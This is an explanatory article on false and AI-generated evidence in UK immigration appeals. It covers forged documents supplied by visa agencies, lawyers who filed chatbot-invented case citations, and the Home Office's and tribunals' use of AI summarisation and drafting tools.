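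Even a correct flag may not show fraud. A student whose exam has somebody else's voice on it has probably cheated, but an appellant whose scanned letter is correctly flagged for AI may only have used an app to sharpen the scan. The October tribunal made the same point about suspected AI use, though Rose quotes it as adding that the possibility of misuse "cannot be underestimated in an increasingly digital era".

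Knowledge is also easier to infer in the English-test cases, because candidates know whether they took their own speaking test. But an appellant who paid an agent to collect documents may not know where a bank statement came from, so proving the statement false does not prove that the appellant lied.

An honest appellant with a disputed bank statement is in one respect better off than a student was, because a customer can usually log in to the account or ask the bank for a fresh copy, while the student could not repeat the original exam. A judge can therefore expect more from the appellant, and may reasonably hold it against one who had time to contact the bank and did not.

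### One appeal, decided twice

Radu is a hypothetical Romanian appellant who must prove that he lived in the UK before the end of 2020. He has a bank statement showing purchases in Leeds between September and December of that year, and a letter from a landlord saying he moved in "around the end of 2020". The Home Office refuses his application, alleging the bank statement is false. He appeals and gets a hearing.

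In the first version, the Home Office's only evidence is that a detector labelled the bank statement "likely AI-generated". The Home Office's representative cannot say which feature caused the flag, and nobody has contacted the bank. If the detector is as accurate as the one in the earlier example, and 5% of documents are again false, about half of the statements it flags are genuine. The flag alone does not make forgery more likely than not, so the Home Office has failed to prove its allegation.

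Radu still has to show that the statement is reliable. At the hearing he opens his bank's app, and the Home Office's representative can see the same purchases on the same dates. The judge accepts the statement, finds that it fits with the landlord's letter and allows the appeal.

If Radu had brought nothing and could not say which bank branch or app he used, the judge might have given the statement little weight. He would then have lost, because the landlord's letter is too vague to prove his case without the statement. The judge should still say clearly that the Home Office had not proved fraud, so that an official reading the decision years later does not mistake a lack of evidence for a finding of dishonesty.

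In the second version, the Home Office asks the bank. A named employee replies in writing that Radu opened his account in March 2021 and that the bank could not have issued a statement for 2020. The Home Office serves the reply on Radu in good time, along with its original question. This evidence is enough to call for an answer from Radu.

Radu agrees that he opened the account in March 2021. He says he paid an adviser £400 to prepare the application and produces their messages to prove it. In one message, the adviser sends him the statement and asks whether to include it. Radu replies, "Yes, use this one."

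The judge accepts that the adviser probably made the statement. But Radu knew when he had opened his account, and he approved a statement covering a period before the account existed. The judge finds that the statement is false and that Radu knew it was. The judge does not assume that the landlord's letter is also forged, but the letter does not show that Radu arrived before the deadline. Without the false statement Radu does not qualify, so the deception was material. His knowledge also makes refusal easier to justify as proportionate. The judge dismisses the appeal.

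Suppose the messages instead showed that the adviser had submitted the statement without sending it to Radu, who had asked only for help with the form. The judge would still find the statement false, and Radu would still lose because he had not proved that he lived in the UK in 2020. But the decision would record that somebody else had deceived the Home Office, and Radu could show it to any official who later accused him of the deception.

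## What must be checked before filing

A false document does the least harm if someone catches it before it reaches the tribunal. When an appellant has a lawyer, the lawyer is best placed to catch it, because they usually see the papers first and can ask the client where they came from. But evidence is harder to check than legal argument, because a lawyer can look up a court case alone but needs someone else's help to confirm a bank statement.

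### Similar documents from one firm's clients

The October tribunal cited *R (on the application of Ahmed and Others) v Entry Clearance Officer* (2026), an Upper Tribunal case involving the East London law firm Zyba Law. The firm had brought judicial review claims for five of its Bangladeshi clients after the Home Office refused them visit visas.

The problem came to light because two of the files happened to reach the same judge. Judge Hoffman gave one client permission to continue his claim in March 2025. Later that month he was preparing for another client's hearing and noticed that the two men's documents were alike. When the tribunal looked at more of the firm's claims, it found further similarities:

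- Seven applicants had put the same telephone number on their visa forms. It belonged to Vision Sylhet Consultancy, an agency in Bangladesh.
- All five clients explained large bank deposits as repaid loans. The letters confirming the loans were almost identical, and in four of the five cases they contained the misspelling "serval" for "several".
- Companies with different names had supplied property valuations. Their letterheads had the same list of services, with "piling" misspelt as "pilling".
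- Several covering letters said the applicant would stay "in the heart of London". One of the addresses was in West Bromwich and another was in Wales.

The tribunal considered innocent explanations, such as that an agency can properly help with a visa form or hand out a template letter, and that people who mostly use cash may call in loans before a trip. But none of the clients filed any evidence, despite two deadlines. The tribunal found that the applicants in all 25 claims it identified had probably relied on fraudulent or misleading documents, most likely supplied by the agency.

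The tribunal based that finding on the pattern and the clients' silence. It had no reply from the letters' supposed writers. It also took account of Home Office information about corruption in Bangladesh, but that information applies to every applicant from the country, so it adds little against any one of them. The repeated misspellings are much stronger evidence, because separate companies are unlikely to make the same mistakes in the same places.

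### When a solicitor has to ask questions

A solicitor does not normally have to investigate whether a client is telling the truth. The tribunal held that a solicitor may act even for a client who knows their account is untrue, as long as the solicitor does not further a dishonest purpose. Otherwise people accused of forgery would struggle to find anyone to defend them.

If "red flags" suggest that the client is using the solicitor's services to carry out a fraud, however, the solicitor must make enquiries before doing any more work on the case. Carrying on without making these enquiries is a breach of professional duty, even if the solicitor had no part in the fraud.

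It is a red flag when several clients of the same nationality, applying under the same immigration rule, have very similar documents and there is no obvious innocent explanation for the similarity. Whether a solicitor should have noticed depends on the size of the firm and how quickly the clients came to it. Two solicitors at Zyba Law handled these cases, and the firm filed five of the claims between August and November 2024.

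One of the clients, Taslima Akter Jhuma, had been refused a visa over an allegedly false marriage certificate. The tribunal said Zyba Law could properly argue on her instructions that the certificate was genuine. But once the firm knew of signs that she and other clients might be part of a wider fraud, it had to find out whether they were.

If a tribunal, an opponent or anyone else gives the solicitor information that makes fraud by the client more likely than not, the solicitor must also help the tribunal prevent an abuse of its process. In judicial review, both sides also have a duty of candour, which means they must disclose relevant material even when it hurts their case. Legal privilege, the client's right to keep communications with a lawyer secret, does not protect communications that further a fraud.

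The firm's principal, Zakir Hussain, told the tribunal that it was not a solicitor's function to compare one client's documents with another's. He wrote that the Home Office had not questioned the documents and that telling one client about another would breach confidentiality. The firm had about 300 judicial review files and would not search them for similar documents unless the tribunal ordered it to.

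The tribunal rejected these arguments. A solicitor who compares two files in their own office reveals nothing to either client, and the firm had already given these papers to the Home Office as part of the claims. The duty to make enquiries applies even when the other side has noticed nothing wrong. Because the firm would not search its files, the tribunal suspended all the firm's visit visa claims, which delayed the claims of clients whose documents had raised no concerns.

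The government's lawyers received the same documents and also missed the pattern, as Hussain could fairly have pointed out. The tribunal found this unsurprising because dozens of lawyers shared that work. At a firm with two solicitors, the same person is much more likely to see both letters containing "serval".

Jhuma's case troubled the tribunal more. Five days after it suspended the claims, the firm filed a new one for her and asked for an exemption, saying that her case shared none of the suspicious features. But she had submitted three of the five kinds of document with her visa application, and the firm had left them out of her bundle. The solicitor responsible, Shafiul Tauhid, had signed a statement of truth. He said he had thought the documents irrelevant because he was challenging a failure to consider her human rights. The tribunal found significant breaches of the duty of candour.

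The Upper Tribunal said it would order both solicitors to explain why it should not take action against them. Tribunals call this their *Hamid* jurisdiction, after a 2012 case about lawyers' conduct. Zyba Law told Legal Futures that no *Hamid* hearing took place and that the criticism was unfair, because the solicitors were not parties to the case and did not have to attend. The tribunal had given the Home Office permission to question the solicitors at the October 2025 hearing, but they had declined to come.

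In April 2026 the Upper Tribunal (2026) dismissed the claims of two of the five clients because of the false documents. By then all but two of the affected applicants had given up their claims, and the firm no longer represented any of them in the proceedings. The firm still said it had not noticed the similarities and denied any involvement with the agency. The 2025 panel had said it had no reason to doubt that denial.

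The judgment does not mention AI, and the copied misspellings suggest ordinary templates. Even if an agency used a chatbot to word every letter differently, a solicitor could still ask the client about the letter. A visa officer in Dhaka questioned another applicant who had used Vision Sylhet this way. His application said his job included fixing computers, but he admitted he knew nothing about them and could not say who had written his employment documents. The tribunal gave the interview only limited weight because the officer had not followed up these answers, but they would have been reason enough for a solicitor to stop before filing the papers.

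### Claims the applicants did not know about

A solicitor also has to know that the client is real and wants to bring the case. The Upper Tribunal's (2026) judgment of 7 May 2026, in a case where a third party had deceived the tribunal, shows what can happen when nobody checks. JR-2024-LON-001654 was one of twelve judicial review claims in the names of 27 people in Pakistan. They had all applied to visit the UK after a death, usually claiming the dead person was a close relative. The deaths and death certificates were real, but much of the other evidence was false.

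The tribunal became suspicious when two families from different parts of Pakistan sent it almost identical hospital letters. Each described a sponsor called Muhammad Irfan who had burns to 65% of his body after a gas explosion. One letter dated the explosion to January 2025 and the other to February. The tribunal wrote to the hospital, Chelsea and Westminster, which confirmed that neither letter was genuine.

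The tribunal found that Globe Path, a visa consultancy in Rawalpindi, had brought all twelve claims without telling the applicants and had forged their signatures on the statements of truth. The consultancy also controlled the email addresses that supposedly belonged to the applicants, so it received the tribunal's questions to them about Globe Path and sent back denials.

The tribunal concluded that Globe Path was protecting its fee. If the Home Office agreed to reconsider a refusal, a new official might grant the visa, and the consultancy could collect its full fee from the client. Globe Path did not want its clients to learn in the meantime that their applications had failed.

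The tribunal found that in eleven of the twelve claims the applicants had agreed to the deception in their visa applications, but not to the court proceedings. In the twelfth, a woman had wanted to make a genuine application, but the consultancy turned it into a false story of bereavement and sold on the documents her sister in England had supplied. The sister told the judges at the hearing that the applicant had known nothing about the claim.

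There is no sign that this case is connected to the Zyba Law case, although the two look similar and Judge Lindsley sat on both panels. The Zyba Law case involved Bangladeshi applicants, a Bangladeshi agency and a London law firm. Here the applicants were Pakistani, and a consultancy in Rawalpindi presented them all as representing themselves. The duties in the Zyba Law judgment could not have prevented this, because there was no solicitor to carry them out.

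The tribunal therefore relied on others for the checks. Someone challenging a visa refusal should file the complete application form and the photograph page of their passport, and the Home Office should file them if the applicant does not. A judge can then compare the photograph with the person on a video call.

The Upper Tribunal also expected the Home Office to examine the documents before agreeing to settle a claim. The Home Office had settled six of the twelve claims. In one of them, a visa officer had already learned from a bank that an account the applicant said was her husband's did not belong to him. The only response in the judicial review claim was one sentence calling the allegation baseless, and the Home Office still agreed to withdraw its refusal.

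The judgment records one of the few suspicions that AI was used to produce false immigration evidence. The tribunal wrote that false Land Registry documents in the claims were "suggestive of the inappropriate use of artificial intelligence". Some had postcodes that did not exist, and others had title numbers that belonged to different houses. A chatbot can make such mistakes, but so can a person changing the address on a real document, so the mistakes are weak evidence of AI use.

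Anyone can pay a small fee to download the official entry for a property in England or Wales, so a solicitor can compare it with the client's copy before filing. For other digital documents, the tribunal suggested asking for the original download and looking at the file's properties.

### Citing cases that do not exist

Generative AI can also introduce false citations into the legal arguments that go with the evidence. These are references to court decisions that do not exist or do not support the point. Case names and reference numbers follow familiar patterns, so an invented one can look normal.

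False citations and false evidence need different checks. A judge can search for a case for free on the National Archives website, and often see within a minute that it is not there, but has no way to search the customer records of a bank in Dhaka. The two problems also tend to have different causes. Someone who forges a bank statement does so on purpose, even if the appellant does not know, whereas a lawyer who files an invented case may just not have looked it up.

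In *R (Ayinde) v London Borough of Haringey* (June 2025), the High Court set out what it expects of lawyers. A barrister, Sarah Forey, had cited five non-existent cases in a housing claim. She argued that her legal points were sound and that she could have cited other cases for them. Her defence compared this to a tin with the wrong label but the right contents, according to the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), which quotes the judgment. The High Court replied that this "entirely misses the point" and referred her to her regulator.

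The High Court dealt at the same time with a solicitor who had relied on his client's research. It held that lawyers cannot rely on their clients to get citations right. It also said that a lawyer who files false citations without proper checks is likely to be referred to a regulator. If the lawyer did it deliberately, the court may involve the police or begin contempt proceedings, which can lead to prison.

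#### *MS (Bangladesh)*: three explanations for one case

The barrister in the Upper Tribunal's *MS (Professional Conduct; AI Generated Documents) Bangladesh* (2025) cited a nonexistent Court of Appeal decision, *Y (China)*, in an appeal he drafted in March 2025. He used it to argue that the first judge had given too much weight to his client's delay. The reference number he gave belongs to *YH (Iraq)*, which is about a different issue.

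At the hearing in June, a judge asked the barrister, Muhammad Mujeebur Rahman, to show him the relevant paragraph. Rahman said he had meant to cite a different case, and then another. The second was a European judgment from 2001, which could not have discussed the 2004 Act he was arguing about. The judges gave him a copy of *Ayinde* to read over lunch. After lunch, he said that he had checked with ChatGPT and that *Y (China)* was real, and he named the three judges who had decided it. He later handed in nine stapled pages, which were an internet printout, not a judgment.

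Four days after the hearing, he wrote that he had intended to cite *YH (Iraq)* and blamed illness for the mistake. In July he finally accepted that he had used ChatGPT to draft the appeal and to produce the nine pages.

The tribunal referred Rahman to the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers. It found that his letter about *YH (Iraq)* had been dishonest, but it did not call in the police or begin contempt proceedings, because he had not known that ChatGPT could invent cases. Lawyers will find it harder to claim such ignorance as time passes. The Board had warned barristers about the problem in October 2023, well before Rahman drafted the appeal.

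A First-tier judge had given Rahman's client permission to appeal on the point about delay, and the Upper Tribunal thought that the fake case, *Y (China)*, might have swayed that decision. Judges can look up every citation, but they do not always have the time or a reason to do so.

#### *UK and Munir*: a search engine and a supervisor

In November 2025 the Upper Tribunal decided two more cases together. In the first, an immigration adviser called Tahir Mohammed had cited *Horleston*, supposedly a 2007 decision, in an asylum appeal. A judge found that the reference number led to a case about equal pay.

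Mohammed at first stated "unequivocally" that he had not used AI to draft the appeal. He then checked his browsing history but could not work out where *Horleston* had come from. His best guess was that he had clicked on "AI Mode" in a Google search without realising. The judges tried Google's AI and got several different lists of who had supposedly decided *Horleston*, depending on how they worded the question. Every judge listed had been on the Court of Appeal at the time, which made each answer more believable.

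The tribunal said it would have referred Mohammed to his regulators if he had not reported himself the day before the hearing.

The second case was a judicial review claim by Fiza Munir, a Pakistani student whom the Home Office had refused permission to stay after her course. The grounds ran to twenty single-spaced pages, and Judge Blundell could not find four of the authorities as cited. One was a distorted version of his own Upper Tribunal decision. The grounds gave it a High Court reference and relied on it for something he had not held.

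Her solicitor, Zubair Rasheed, said that a part-time trainee had written the grounds from an old template, blogs and personal notes. Rasheed said he had not checked them because his mother was seriously ill. Questioning revealed that the trainee was his brother, whom Rasheed now described as a "very junior caseworker". The medical evidence did not show that their mother was ill when the firm filed the claim. Rasheed also believed that his staff had no way to use AI, although they all had access to Google.

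The tribunal referred him to the Solicitors Regulation Authority. His brother had also worked on perhaps two to four other cases, and the firm's records did not show which. The clients in those cases may also have unknowingly filed false citations.

#### Sarker Solicitors

A 2026 decision, UI-2025-002601, concerned another East London firm, Sarker Solicitors. Rose reports that two people there had used AI to write the grounds of appeal and the skeleton argument, the written outline of a party's case. Both reported themselves to the Solicitors Regulation Authority. Judge Keith, who had also sat in the cases of Mohammed and Rasheed, said that the "serious procedural irregularities" came more from the solicitors' misuse of AI than from AI itself.

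### What lawyers now have to confirm

*Ayinde* received wide coverage, but the Upper Tribunal saw a considerable increase in fictitious cases in the second half of 2025. It responded by changing the form for starting a judicial review claim. A lawyer who files the form must now confirm three things about every authority cited in it or in the attached documents:

1. The case exists.
2. A reader can find it using the citation given.
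3. It supports the legal point for which the lawyer has cited it.

*Y (China)* would fail the first test. Judge Blundell's own decision, as the grounds in Munir's claim presented it, would pass the first but fail the other two. The third test takes the longest because the lawyer has to read the case, but it also catches a mistake that software for checking reference numbers would miss.

The tribunal said that a lawyer who signs this confirmation but has cited false authorities should ordinarily expect to be referred to their regulator. It planned to change other forms in the same way. The confirmation should make lawyers more careful, but it covers only the law. The form already included a declaration that the facts were true, and in the Pakistani cases Globe Path had forged the applicants' signatures under it.

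Supervisors remain responsible for work they delegate to junior staff. They must warn staff about using general-purpose AI for legal research and check what they write. The tribunal considered a supervisor who lets a junior's false citation through likely to be more at fault than a lawyer who misses their own, because the supervisor has failed to train the junior as well as failing the client and the tribunal. Rasheed told the judges that another employee had completed the claim form and signed it in his name, so the confirmation will help only if the person whose name is on the form has read it.

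Supervisors also need to know what their staff type into chatbots. Mohammed had used ChatGPT to improve emails to clients and to summarise Home Office decision letters. The tribunal said this breached client confidentiality and waived legal privilege, because uploading papers to such a tool places them "on the internet in the public domain". A lawyer who does this may be referred to their regulator and should report the breach to the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. The tribunal thought closed tools such as Microsoft Copilot could do the same work without these risks.

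The tribunal's description of ChatGPT as "open source", apparently meaning open to the public, is too broad. Text typed into ChatGPT goes to the company that runs it, not to a public web page. Other courts may therefore take a narrower view of when a lawyer loses privilege by using ChatGPT. The concern about confidentiality is still sound. An asylum decision letter may describe what happened to the client and name relatives still in danger, and the client may never have agreed to share that with a technology company.

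### Appellants without a lawyer

Unrepresented appellants have more to gain from AI than lawyers do. A chatbot can explain a refusal letter in the appellant's own language, list the documents they still need, or reorganise a rambling statement. An appellant who cannot afford a lawyer may have no other help before the deadline.

The main risk in drafting with a chatbot is that it adds facts. Suppose an appellant writes, "My sister sends money when she can," and asks a chatbot to make it more persuasive. It returns, "My sister sends me £200 every month, and I depend on it for food and rent." The transfer receipts show three payments in a year. A judge comparing this statement with the receipts could reasonably conclude that the appellant was lying, although his original sentence was true. Before filing the new version, he needs to check it and remove any fact he did not supply.

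Drafting can also easily become forgery. A landlord may use a chatbot to write a letter about a tenant, then read it and sign it. If the tenant generates the same letter and signs the landlord's name, the letter is a false document even if everything in it is true.

Translation carries similar risks. In *AA v SOSHD*, a First-tier asylum appeal from October 2026, the appellant's solicitors filed a letter from a witness who said he had known the appellant through political activity in Egypt. According to Lee, the witness told the judge that he had written the letter with someone's help and that his daughter had translated it into English. The judge then noticed that the letter ended with an offer to adapt it to "a formal affidavit format" or use more neutral wording.

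This was plainly a chatbot addressing its user. When the judge asked, the witness said he had written the letter in Arabic and used ChatGPT to translate it. His daughter had then compared the two versions. The judge thought it unfortunate that the solicitors had missed the chatbot's words and the tribunal had to notice them. He also criticised the lack of a proper witness statement with a statement of truth.

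The translation did not become a major issue in the appeal. Because a person had checked the letter, the Home Office's representative did not argue that it deserved less weight for having been translated with ChatGPT. He argued that the witness had gone further than the appellant's own account of his political involvement, an objection he could also have made if a professional had translated the letter. Still, the witness's first answer did not mention ChatGPT, and a less patient judge might have taken that as concealment. The solicitors could have avoided the problem by reading to the end of the letter, filing the Arabic original and saying how the witness had translated it.

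An unrepresented appellant can check citations as a lawyer would, by searching for each case on the National Archives website and reading the relevant part. If limited English makes that impossible, it is safer to leave the cases out and explain the facts, since immigration judges already know the law they apply. An appellant tells the judge far more by writing "I sent the bank statement in March and nobody considered it" than by citing *Y (China)*.

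AI can also make an argument far too long. In 2026 the Employment Appeal Tribunal, which hears appeals in workplace disputes, warned about this after receiving a 300-page argument written with AI. A chatbot can write 300 pages much faster than a judge can read them, and the other side may have to pay a lawyer to read them too. The length can also hurt the person who filed the argument, because the judge may miss a good point deep in the document.

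### A hundred incidents

Matthew Lee, a barrister, has been collecting UK cases that involve false citations and other AI-related errors. He knew of two or three in February 2025 and had 100 entries by late October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). He had expected the technology to improve enough by then that such errors would no longer be a significant problem.

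| Where the incident arose | Share of the 100 entries |
|---|---|
| Employment Tribunal | 24% |
| First-tier Tribunal | 21% |
| High Court | 17% |
| Upper Tribunal | 16% |
| Other courts and bodies | 22% |

The First-tier and Upper Tribunals also deal with tax, benefits and other subjects, so their combined 37% is not a figure for immigration.

People without lawyers account for 64% of the entries, and lawyers or their firms for 18%. The remaining 18% are mixed, unclear or in another category. Lee includes companies without a lawyer and lawyers representing themselves in the first group. He warns that these figures do not show which group makes more mistakes. Comparing the groups would require knowing how many documents each filed and how closely judges and opponents checked those documents.

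He also warns that the collection includes suspected and disputed incidents as well as confirmed ones, and that his classification is provisional. Inclusion does not prove that anyone used AI or behaved dishonestly. The total counts entries, which may not all be separate judgments. Some of the growth may have come from judges looking harder after *Ayinde*, although the Upper Tribunal's account of late 2025 suggests that false citations were also increasing.

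The collection cannot show how common AI-generated evidence is, because it includes only fakes that someone has detected. An invented case can be added as soon as somebody searches for the citation and finds nothing. A forged bank statement can't be checked in a public database, so if nobody asks the bank, the judgment will describe it as evidence of, for example, where the appellant lived.

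## AI errors by the Home Office and AI use by judges

The Home Office and immigration judges also use generative AI. Errors it introduces into their work can be harder for an appellant to find than a lawyer's false citation, because the appellant may not know that they used it.

### The missing policy note on Morocco

In July 2026 The Law Platform, a legal news site, retold a Guardian report about a Moroccan woman who had sought asylum in the UK with her child. She said she had fled a forced child marriage, rape and years of violence. She feared that her husband, whom she described as a powerful convicted criminal, would kill her if she returned. The Home Office's refusal letter cited a Country Policy and Information Note (CPIN) dated July 2021, which supposedly showed Morocco could protect women in her position.

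A CPIN is a report by the Home Office's country specialists. Caseworkers use CPINs to decide claims, and Home Office representatives use them to defend refusals. The Home Office publishes them on GOV.UK, where judges and appellants can also read them.

The Upper Tribunal judge could not find this note in the public records, and the Home Office's country policy team could not confirm that it existed. The judge concluded that "it appears that no such CPIN has ever existed". The Home Office first pointed to an archive that did not contain the note. It later produced a different document, an unpublished internal Country Information Note that it had not disclosed during the case. That document recorded that child marriage was widespread in Morocco and that Moroccan law did not explicitly make marital rape a crime. It did not describe the country as generally safe for women escaping forced marriages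 or violent husbands.

The judge suspected that AI had been used but made no finding that it had, and he was much firmer about the missing note. He wrote that the references to the note "bear hallmarks consistent with the use of artificial intelligence", and raised the possibility of a hallucination (false but plausible information from an AI model). He said that if this was the cause, it was "an extremely serious failing". A caseworker might instead have cited the internal document under the wrong name, since the two titles are so similar, but that would not explain why the letter relied on a conclusion the internal document did not contain.

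The judge compared relying on a nonexistent document to relying on "bogus evidence". The comparison is fair to the effect on the woman, who had to answer a claim about Morocco that had no source. But The Law Platform reports no finding that anyone at the Home Office meant to deceive her, as a forger would.

A Home Office spokesperson said the department assesses every application individually using the latest available evidence, but did not directly address the judge's remarks about AI. The woman's appeal was still open in July. She still has to show she would be in danger in Morocco, so she will not win just because the note does not exist.

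An invented source can undermine a decision even if nobody establishes where it came from. In Canada, an adjudicator relied on a "phantom" citation in removing a man's refugee status, and a Federal Court judge said the error undermined the decision (Mach, 2026, *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*).

### Invented sources in a real policy note

The Home Office's policy notes on Colombia may cite sources that ChatGPT invented. Robert Karl, an academic at Minerva University in the United States, reviewed the notes as an outside expert for the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, who monitors the Home Office's immigration work. He found two footnotes whose links included a redirect from ChatGPT, which suggests that someone had copied them from the chatbot. One of the two was among three sources that he thought ChatGPT had "hallucinated", according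 to *Home Office country information on Afghanistan and Colombia* by the Electronic Immigration Network (EIN), a legal information service. Karl still described the quality of the sources as "generally good".

The Home Office agreed that it should declare when it has used AI in these notes. It did not agree to explain how it used AI, and pointed out that it does not publish its search engine queries either. The comparison is weak because a chatbot, unlike an ordinary search engine, can describe pages that do not exist.

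### The two asylum tools

The Home Office has also given its asylum caseworkers two AI tools. Asylum Case Summarisation summarises claimants' interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. Asylum Policy Search is a chat tool that finds and summarises country information, including CPINs. Both write new text, so they can leave out or reword a fact that matters, as *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* points out. Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, published the report in October 2026 after a six-month investigation.

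According to the group, both tools run on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the Home Office accesses through a Microsoft service. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a newer model might do better, but the error rates below are for the tools the Home Office has been using.

It is not known whether either tool was involved in the Morocco letter. The Home Office designed the search tool so that a caseworker must open the full policy note before relying on it. A caseworker who tried to open the July 2021 note would have found that it was not there.

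### What the pilots found

The Home Office tested the tools in 2024. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compares caseworkers who had a tool with those who did not.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| When | May to June and September to October 2024 | October to December 2024 |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
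| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Rollout to all asylum caseworkers | From April 2026 | From July 2025 |

The 23-minute saving cut the time to review a transcript by 32%, from about 72 minutes to 49. Most of the search tool's saving, about 25 minutes, came while caseworkers were writing the decision.

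Technical specialists read every interview summary before a caseworker saw it and removed 9% for being inaccurate or incomplete. Those cases went ahead without a summary, so the caseworkers never worked from the summaries most likely to mislead them.

This limits what the pilot can show about the quality of decisions. Reviewers re-examined a sample of decisions and upheld a similar proportion in both groups. They did not attribute any of the decisions they failed to uphold to the summary tool. That is reassuring about the summaries that passed the specialists' check, but it does not show what happens when a caseworker receives one of the 9% that did not pass.

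Users had mixed opinions of the summaries. In a survey after the first phase, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. The Home Office reports that 23% were not fully confident in the summaries' content. Only 26 people answered the survey, so the 23% is probably six people. Users of the search tool said it gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries.

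The Home Office acknowledged that the pilots were small, that it had chosen the offices because they were available, and that participants recorded their own times. It recommended fixing these limitations before a full rollout and monitoring the tools closely afterwards.

### What counts as a failed summary

After the Home Office rolled out its AI tool for summarising asylum interviews, its specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 139 passed, 45 failed and 19 were in neither group. The specialists reviewed 56 summaries a second time, and 30 of those failed again.

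EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that the 45 first-round failures are 22% of the sample and the 30 second-round failures are 15%. Open Rights Group called both failure rates significantly higher than the pilot's 9%.

The sample is small, so the true rate of first-round failure was probably between 17% and 28%, assuming the specialists chose the 203 summaries at random. A bigger difficulty is that the definition of failure changed after the pilot. In the pilot, specialists removed a summary if it was inaccurate or had information missing. Under the Home Office's later test, which Illingworth quotes, a summary fails if it is "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores 2 or below for consistency, meaning factual accuracy.

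The specialists also score each summary for relevance, including whether it omits the most important facts from the interview, but a low relevance score cannot make a summary fail. The later test is therefore more lenient than the pilot's about missing facts, although a summary could fail it for being unhelpful even if it contained no errors.

Suppose a woman says in her interview that she went to the police twice, and that the second time the officer phoned her husband to come and collect her. The summary reads, "She reported the abuse to the police on two occasions." This is accurate and might well help a caseworker understand the case, but it leaves out the reason she could not rely on the police. A caseworker who read only the summary might refuse her claim because she had been able to report the abuse.

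Open Rights Group estimates that the specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced in those four months. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, so the group assumed about 70,000, based on the number of asylum cases the department handles each month. A random sample of 203 can give a reasonable estimate of the error rate whatever the total. The low percentage matters more for the claimants, because almost every summary went to a caseworker without the specialist check used in the pilot.

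Anna Turley, the minister responsible for asylum, confirmed in August 2026 that the Home Office was no longer testing the search tool.

### Whether a bad summary has changed a decision

No published figure links a failed summary to a wrong decision, and the later checks scored only the summaries. Claimants are also unlikely to discover an error in a summary. Turley wrote that asylum seekers are "not specifically told" about the use of AI in their claims, and Illingworth reports that they cannot see the summary, although they can correct the record of their interview. Caseworkers can report problems to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months.

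The government's main defence is that a person reads the evidence and makes the decision. Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, a record of a ministerial answer, says caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim. Routine quality checks also cover whether the caseworker considered every document submitted. A caseworker who reads the whole transcript should notice that the summary omits the telephone call to the husband.

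Illingworth sees a contradiction here, because the 23 minutes were saved on reviewing the transcript. In his view, the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. That is too strong, because people can read a long document faster when they already know what it is about, and pilot users said the summary refreshed their memory of a case. Some users also said they saved little time because the summary did not show where in the transcript each fact came from, which suggests that they were going back to check. But the pilot did not measure how carefully anyone read the transcript. It relied on interviews to find out whether caseworkers depended too much on the tool, and people do not always notice what has influenced them.

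The tools' effect on delays is also unclear. The savings in the pilots add up to an hour per case, but Open Rights Group found that the monthly number of initial asylum decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time between interview and decision had risen by 29%. These figures make it hard to argue that the time saved has shortened the wait for claimants, but they do not show that the tools slowed decisions, since staffing, policy or the mix of cases may also have changed.

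Some of the evidence that could settle these questions is not public. In June 2026 the Information Commissioner ruled that the Home Office could withhold information about how it had evaluated the pilots, because the information concerned the formulation of policy and had been supplied in confidence (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools and commission an independent audit. It also commissioned a legal opinion from the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, which was published in March 2026. According to EIN, they concluded that aspects of the Home Office's use of AI in asylum cases are likely to be unlawful, particularly where applicants do not know about it. The opinion shows the arguments that a claimant's lawyers could make, though it is not a court ruling.

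The Chief Inspector may also look into the tools. He has asked Open Rights Group for more information while he plans next year's inspections, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The Home Office told WIRED that it regularly monitors the tools and has committed to publishing updated evaluations.

### Copilot in the tribunals

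Immigration judges have their own AI tool, a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that their training materials encourage them to use it before a hearing to index and summarise the two sides' bundles, set out a timeline and list the issues in dispute. Copilot can then put those issues into a template for the decision. Once the judge has written the decision, Copilot can check it against the evidence and arguments for anything the judge has not dealt with.

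Judges may not use the tool for analysis, and they remain solely responsible for their decisions. HM Courts and Tribunals Service said the tool focuses on transcribing decisions that judges dictate, and that AI plays no part in analysing or balancing the evidence. The training materials describe the tool more broadly.

The main argument for the tool is that it saves judges time. The tribunals have a record backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals, nearly double that of a year earlier, and judges must deliver decisions within two weeks of a hearing. In a training video, Lord Justice Dingemans, the senior president of tribunals, said judges could arrive at hearings better prepared because the tool had already done this work.

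Guidance from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2025) made Copilot Chat available on judges' own devices and requires any use of AI to protect the integrity of the justice system. It warns that AI can invent cases and quotations. According to EIN, the guidance allows judges to use AI to support their own reading of the evidence and legal documents, but not to replace it. It also tells them not to put confidential information into public AI tools.

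In a 2025 ruling, one judge disclosed that he had used Copilot, mainly to summarise documents. He said he had treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate, and that he had not used AI for legal research (Legal Futures, *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling*).

The barristers and AI specialists in Eastern Eye's article say that current models are unreliable and need close monitoring before tribunals use them widely. The article does not identify a ruling that went wrong because of Copilot, but summarising is hard to separate from analysing in practice. Listing the issues in dispute means deciding what the case is about, and if Copilot leaves out an issue, the judge may not prepare for it.

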